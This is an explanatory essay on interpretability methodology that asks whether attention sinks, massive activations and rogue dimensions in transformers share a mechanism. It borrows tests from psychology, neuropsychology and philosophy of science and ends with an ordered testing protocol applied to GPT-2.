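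The researchers averaged the embeddings of each scale's statements, then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of scales and, separately, between their labels. They flagged a possible jangle when the scales' similarity was above 0.64 but the labels' was below 0.25, and a possible jingle when the labels' similarity was above 0.50 but the scales' was below 0.37. They found 164 possible jangles and 340 possible jingles among about 105,000 pairs. One possible jangle was a "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale, both with statements about how confident people feel about themselves.

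To check the embeddings, Wulff and Mata used them to predict how strongly people's scores on different scales correlate. The predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real figures on data the model had trained on, and 0.63 on data it hadn't, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. These correlations measure how well text predicts people's answers, not what share of the flagged pairs are real fallacies. The number of flagged pairs depends on the cutoffs, which the researchers derived by assuming that the collection covers between 5 and 100 distinct traits.

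Correcting one fallacy can also create the other. When Wulff and Mata regrouped the scales under 150 labels, 18 jangles and 136 jingles remained. With 68 labels, there were 13 jangles and 215 jingles.

Another weakness of embeddings is that they respond to wording. *What are we really measuring?* argues that different traits can look alike because their questionnaires share linguistic conventions. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, also by Wulff and Mata (2025), gives the example of self-reported stress and stress measured by cortisol, which are close in meaning but may be different things. The paper recommends that experts make the final decision.

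A similar search of interpretability papers would probably match "null attention" with "attention sink", since descriptions of both include heavy attention to the first token. It would probably also match massive activations with rogue dimensions, because papers describe both as very large values in a few channels. But it could easily miss the link between massive activations and attention sinks, since papers describe massive activations in terms of channel values and sinks in terms of attention.

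### Links between separate literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied links of that last kind. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less sticky, while others reported thick blood and sticky platelets in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial found that it helped some patients.

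Literature-based discovery looks for a middle term B that connects A in one literature with C in another. By 2021, researchers had connected both heavy attention and rogue dimensions with the first token, so a search for middle terms could have suggested that the two were related. It might not have saved much time, because Bondarenko and colleagues proposed such a link that same year. It would also have produced many false leads, since the first token is unusual in several ways and appears in papers on many subjects.

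### Running every detector on the same models

Researchers can check for overlap by running every published detector on the same models and texts, much as psychologists can give the same people two questionnaires. This is more direct than comparing descriptions. It would also take little compute, because most of the detectors need only a model's activations and attention weights.

The result would be a table of the tokens, channels and heads that each detector selects. Some detectors return different kinds of things, but massive activations are single cells, so their tokens can be compared with sinks and their channels with rogue dimensions. If one detector selects a of n tokens and another selects b, chance predicts

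expected overlap = a · b / n

If two detectors each select 2 of 128 tokens, the overlap expected by chance is 0.03 tokens, so even one shared token would be notable. However, many detectors favour the first token, so a fair comparison should also report the overlap without it.

The table should include competing versions of the same detector, such as the different formulas for the sink rate. If they disagree, they may be measuring different things under one name. The table should also give raw scores, because fixed cutoffs don't suit every model. McClendon and colleagues found that the usual cutoffs for massive activations don't transfer to small models. They instead measured the size of the largest channel and the biggest ratio between neighbouring channels when ranked by size, which shows how far the leading channels stand apart from the rest. In Pythia-410m, this ratio rose from about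 1 to about 17 during training.

A narrow definition can also cause researchers to miss a match. Hengyu Li's definition of a sink covered only BOS, so three heads in Pythia-160m seemed to behave like sink heads without having a sink. These heads concentrated their attention on a few other tokens.

Overlap above chance still doesn't establish a single mechanism. Sullivan's *Long-term potentiation* describes a 1973 study in which Bliss and Lømo stimulated nerve cells in rabbits and measured three signs of a lasting increase in their response. The signs appeared in 43%, 40% and 57% of experiments, and all three appeared together in 29%. If the signs had been unrelated, all three would have appeared together in about 10% of experiments. Bliss and Lømo nevertheless concluded that two independent mechanisms were responsible.

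### Seven tests on one pair

Researchers can test a candidate duplicate mechanism in at least seven ways. The table compares the results for attention sinks and massive activations.

| Test | What it can establish | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared location | The two are worth comparing | Usually the same tokens |
| Simultaneous onset | Which one could have caused the other | Massive activations usually appear first or in the same layer |
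| Ablation | A finished model needs one to produce the other | True in Llama-3-8B, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m |
| Retraining with one suppressed | A model can learn one without the other | Sinks can form without massive activations |
| Supplying the function | The phenomenon meets a particular need | An extra key and value prevent massive activations, and gates for each head nearly remove both |
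| Mathematical derivation | One must follow from the other | Massive activations make keys nearly constant, but heads need not attend to them |
| Repetition | How widely a result holds | The link differs between model families |

None of these studies measured how often the tests give a wrong answer, so the methods can't be ranked by error rate. The only evidence of their reliability so far is how they performed in a handful of cases. Researchers could estimate error rates by building small models in which two phenomena are known to share a mechanism or not, then applying each test blind.

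### Location and timing

Researchers who look only at the most extreme token can easily overstate how closely two phenomena share a location. Hengyu Li compared the attention each position receives with the size of its largest activation. The rank correlation was 0.34 in Llama-3-8B, 0.29 in Pythia-410m and −0.11 in GPT-2. Attention and activation size both peak at the first token in these models, but they are only loosely related across all positions.

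A lack of overlap can be more informative. Rogue dimensions and massive activations occupy different channels in LLaMA2-7B, so they can't be the same thing in that model, even if they have a common cause. But this comparison only works if the measurements come from the same point in the network, which probably wasn't true of the attention maps and output norms that seemed to disagree in DINOv2-L.

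Timing can rule out a proposed cause that appears after its effect, but a similar time course is only weak evidence that two phenomena share a mechanism. In a small model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the massive activation grew and then shrank, but so did all 98 sizeable channels they tracked in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5. Most of these channels were not massive.

The choice of measure can also change the apparent timing. In layer 5 of the same model, the massive activation peaked near step 20,000, but its ratio to the median kept rising to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

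The gap between checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during training) limits how precisely researchers can time a change. Hengyu Li tracked two measures in Pythia-410m, one based on attention patterns and one on weights. Both passed half of their final change between the checkpoints at 4.2 billion and 8.4 billion tokens, so they could have passed it up to 4.2 billion tokens apart.

### Ablation in both directions

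Ablation is stronger evidence because researchers change one phenomenon and observe the effect on the other. Ideally, they would remove each in turn. In a trained model with a causal mask, however, this can't work in both directions for a sink at the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its activations don't depend on whether later tokens attend to it. Blocking their attention would remove the sink but leave the massive activation unchanged, regardless of why the model learned it. To test whether removing the sink also removes the massive activation, researchers have to train a new model.

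If large channels are redundant, removing them one at a time can make an attention sink seem barely dependent on them. McClendon and colleagues removed large channels from Pythia-410m at training step 16,000. Removing any one of the channels that stayed large through the end of training lowered attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

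Hengyu Li held the same three channels fixed in the fully trained Pythia-410m, and attention to BOS rose by 0.07 instead of falling. The two studies used different checkpoints and removal methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but even the direction of an ablation's effect can depend on such choices.

It is also difficult to choose a fair control, because a channel's size can affect the result. When McClendon and colleagues enlarged channels in their small model, further training removed only about 20% of the excess from a small random channel and far more from the massive activation. A group of 16 large channels responded almost as strongly as the massive activation, so the response depended on size and not on which channel was involved. Hengyu Li's controls were also random channels, most of which would have had ordinary values. They show that the massive channels matter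 more than ordinary ones, but not whether any equally large change would have done the same damage.

The replacement value matters too. Zeroing DINOv2's registers misled researchers about how much the model depends on their content, probably because zero is often a value that doesn't occur in training.

### Retraining and double dissociation

Training a model with one phenomenon suppressed avoids disrupting a finished network. If the other phenomenon still forms, it doesn't require the first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a variant in which attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 637, but the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 73.9%.

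Changing a training setting can also make two phenomena rise and fall together even if they don't share a mechanism. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models at five learning rates. The sink ratio and the largest activation were both smallest at the lowest rate (18.6% and 1,447), higher at the middle rates, and lower again at the highest. Their rank correlation across the five runs was 0.9. Learning rate affects much of what a model learns, so a correlation across learning rates may only reflect how well training went.

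Removing one phenomenon while the other survives is a single dissociation. It doesn't prove that they have separate mechanisms, because one may be more sensitive to damage to a shared mechanism. Suppose X needs the shared mechanism at 80% strength, while Y needs only 30%. Damage that reduces the mechanism to 50% will remove X and spare Y. No amount of damage to that mechanism could remove Y and spare X, so also finding an intervention that does this would rule out the explanation. Neuropsychologists call the two results together a double dissociation.

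The best-known example of damage disrupting two abilities separately comes from memory research. After surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Skill learning depends on the basal ganglia, and damage there can impair it while sparing memory for facts and events. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) breaks the usual reasoning into two steps. If damage can disrupt each ability separately, the abilities have different mechanisms, and if they have different mechanisms, they are different kinds of thing.

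Both steps can fail. For the first, Craver cites a 1995 paper by David Plaut, who damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words, while severe damage in another mainly impaired concrete ones. Neither place was devoted to one type of word, and both types used the same network. For the second, Craver notes that disease can destroy either kidney and spare the other, though the two are copies of one kind of mechanism. Craver therefore argues that researchers should split a category only if the parts also differ in what triggers them, what they do or how they arose.

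Selection can also produce a misleading double dissociation. Neuropsychologists often rely on a few unusual patients, and among enough noisy test scores some opposite patterns will appear by chance. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained about 40 variants, so they also had many chances to find contrasting results. But all four of their runs without early positions had sink ratios of 13% or less and largest activations above 7,000, so chance probably doesn't explain that side of their double dissociation. The more serious doubt is still whether 64-token texts were a fair test of those models.

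Unlike the patient H.M., who had an ordinary brain before his operation, a retrained DynamicTanh model never had the ordinary design. Its sinks therefore don't show that the sinks in LLaMA2-7B work without massive activations.

### Supplying the function

If a phenomenon exists because it performs a function in the model, giving the model a direct way to perform that function should make the phenomenon unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations in GPT-2 this way, and gated attention removes most sinks in the same way. This is the most direct of the seven tests of a phenomenon's function.

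Replacing a model component can't show that two phenomena are one mechanism, even when both disappear, because the replacement may remove the need for two separate mechanisms. It may also change more than researchers intended. Gated attention improved language models even when the gate couldn't switch heads off, so some of its effects may be unrelated to sinks.

The test is more useful for finding cases where one name covers different things. In Fesser and colleagues' vision transformer, a gate removed silent sinks but not broadcasting ones, so the name "sink" had covered two functions. Gated attention likewise separated massive activations from rogue dimensions in Qwen3-Next.

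### Mathematical derivation

A derivation can show that one finding must follow from another, which experiments alone cannot do. It gave the clearest result of any test on the compression valley, which follows from a single row with a very large norm.

Researchers can also use mathematics to identify correlations they should ignore. Hengyu Li tried to predict how much repeated use of a head's attention pattern would temporarily amplify differences between tokens. Adding a set of measures that included the Kreiss constant increased the explained share of variance by 0.67. But a theorem already ties the Kreiss constant to the size of such amplification, so the correlation showed nothing new about transformers. Without the constant, the other measures in the set explained almost none of the variance (0.005), and Li counted the result as negative.

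Comparing trained models with random ones can reveal the same problem. Before Li corrected for the causal mask, the Kreiss constant was 11.314 (the square root of the text length, 128) for every attention matrix in the study, including randomised ones. It therefore contained no information about what the models had learned.

A derivation holds only under its assumptions. The derivation for massive activations covers a token's key but not the learned queries, so it doesn't guarantee an attention sink. Similar formulas also don't prove a shared cause. For example, attention sinks and rogue dimensions both work by increasing a divisor, but a different gate removes each.

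### Repetition across models and seeds

A result from one model may depend on its architecture, its training data or chance. Repeating the experiment while changing only the random seed isolates the effect of chance. McClendon and colleagues found that the seed changed which channels became massive and how many there were, which ranged from one to three. A claim about a specific channel therefore applies only to one trained model.

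Training the same model with different random seeds can also test whether two phenomena vary together. Across repeated runs of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the number of channels that stayed massive had almost no correlation with the total attention to the sink. This is evidence against the idea that stronger sinks need a greater number of massive channels, but it doesn't show whether they need channels with larger activations.

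Repeating the Llama-3-8B ablation across model families showed that its result didn't generalise, but not why, because the models differed in several ways. Researchers could test Hengyu Li's explanation by clamping the massive channels in two models that differ only in their normalisation. McClendon and colleagues have already trained small models with LayerNorm and RMSNorm in matched configurations, which could be used for this test.

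### When the answer depends on the level of description

Even perfect experiments might not settle whether two mechanisms are the same. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention always plays some part in deciding this. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) explains his argument with medical examples. A common rule would split schizophrenia into two disorders if it had two underlying mechanisms, and lump major and minor depression together if they shared one. But applying this rule requires counting mechanisms, and Craver finds three obstacles to that.

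Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail at which they are described. At a general level, LLaMA2-7B, GPT-2 and a DynamicTanh model share a mechanism: attention heads attend to a default token when nothing relevant is present. At a finer level, LLaMA2-7B uses neuron 7890 to write to channel 2533, and the same model trained with a different seed would probably use a different neuron and channel. The description should be detailed enough to show real differences, but not so detailed that every model becomes its own category.

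Another obstacle is deciding which components belong to a mechanism. All heads in a model share the sink mechanism if it includes only the feed-forward block that writes the large values, but each head has its own version if the mechanism also includes the queries that make the head attend to the sink.

Different causes can also lead to the same disease process, and one cause can lead to several. Similarly, in LLaMA2-7B, first tokens and full stops reach the same amplifier by different routes. Someone would count two mechanisms if they classified sinks by origin, but only one if they classified them by amplifier.

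Whether to count attention sinks and massive activations as one mechanism or two depends on the purpose. An engineer quantizing a model should separate them, because only the massive activations cause rounding errors. Someone deciding which tokens to keep in memory for a Llama model can often treat them together, because both occur at the first token. A claim that two phenomena are the same mechanism should therefore state its level of description. The question still isn't arbitrary, because the experimental results are the same for both people.

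Phenomena that share a mechanism don't always need a shared name. Craver's 2004 paper mentions rusting, burning and breathing, which all involve oxidation. Chemists benefit from knowing what these processes have in common, but a firefighter still needs a separate word for burning.

### A protocol, applied to GPT-2

These results suggest an order for the tests, with the cheapest first:

1. State the claim, including the model, the level of description, and whether "the same" refers to location, cause or function.
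2. Run both detectors on the same texts and compare their overlap with chance.
3. Work out how much of the overlap follows from the definitions or the architecture.
4. Ablate each phenomenon where the order of computation allows it, using realistic replacement values and controls of similar size.
5. Train models in which one phenomenon is suppressed or unnecessary, and look for the other.
6. Repeat the decisive experiment with new seeds and in another model family.

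Comparing channel numbers could help test the claim that massive activations and rogue dimensions in GPT-2 have the same cause. Each phenomenon involves three prominent channels out of 768. Two detectors that each selected three channels at random would select the same three about once in 75 million attempts, so a complete match would be strong evidence that the phenomena share a location. Nobody has confirmed the channel numbers, though. Some of the overlap would also follow from the definitions, because a channel that is large at every token is also large at the first.

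The ablation step is still missing. Researchers could replace the values in the three channels with their averages over many texts, once at only the first token and once at only the other tokens. This would show whether the model uses the large values differently at the first token than at the others.

The main evidence comes from retraining. Kaul and colleagues made two changes to GPT-2, and each removed mostly one of the two phenomena. This suggests that the phenomena have at least partly separate causes in GPT-2, even if they share channels. The small Llama2 model didn't show the same separation, so the conclusion applies only to GPT-2.
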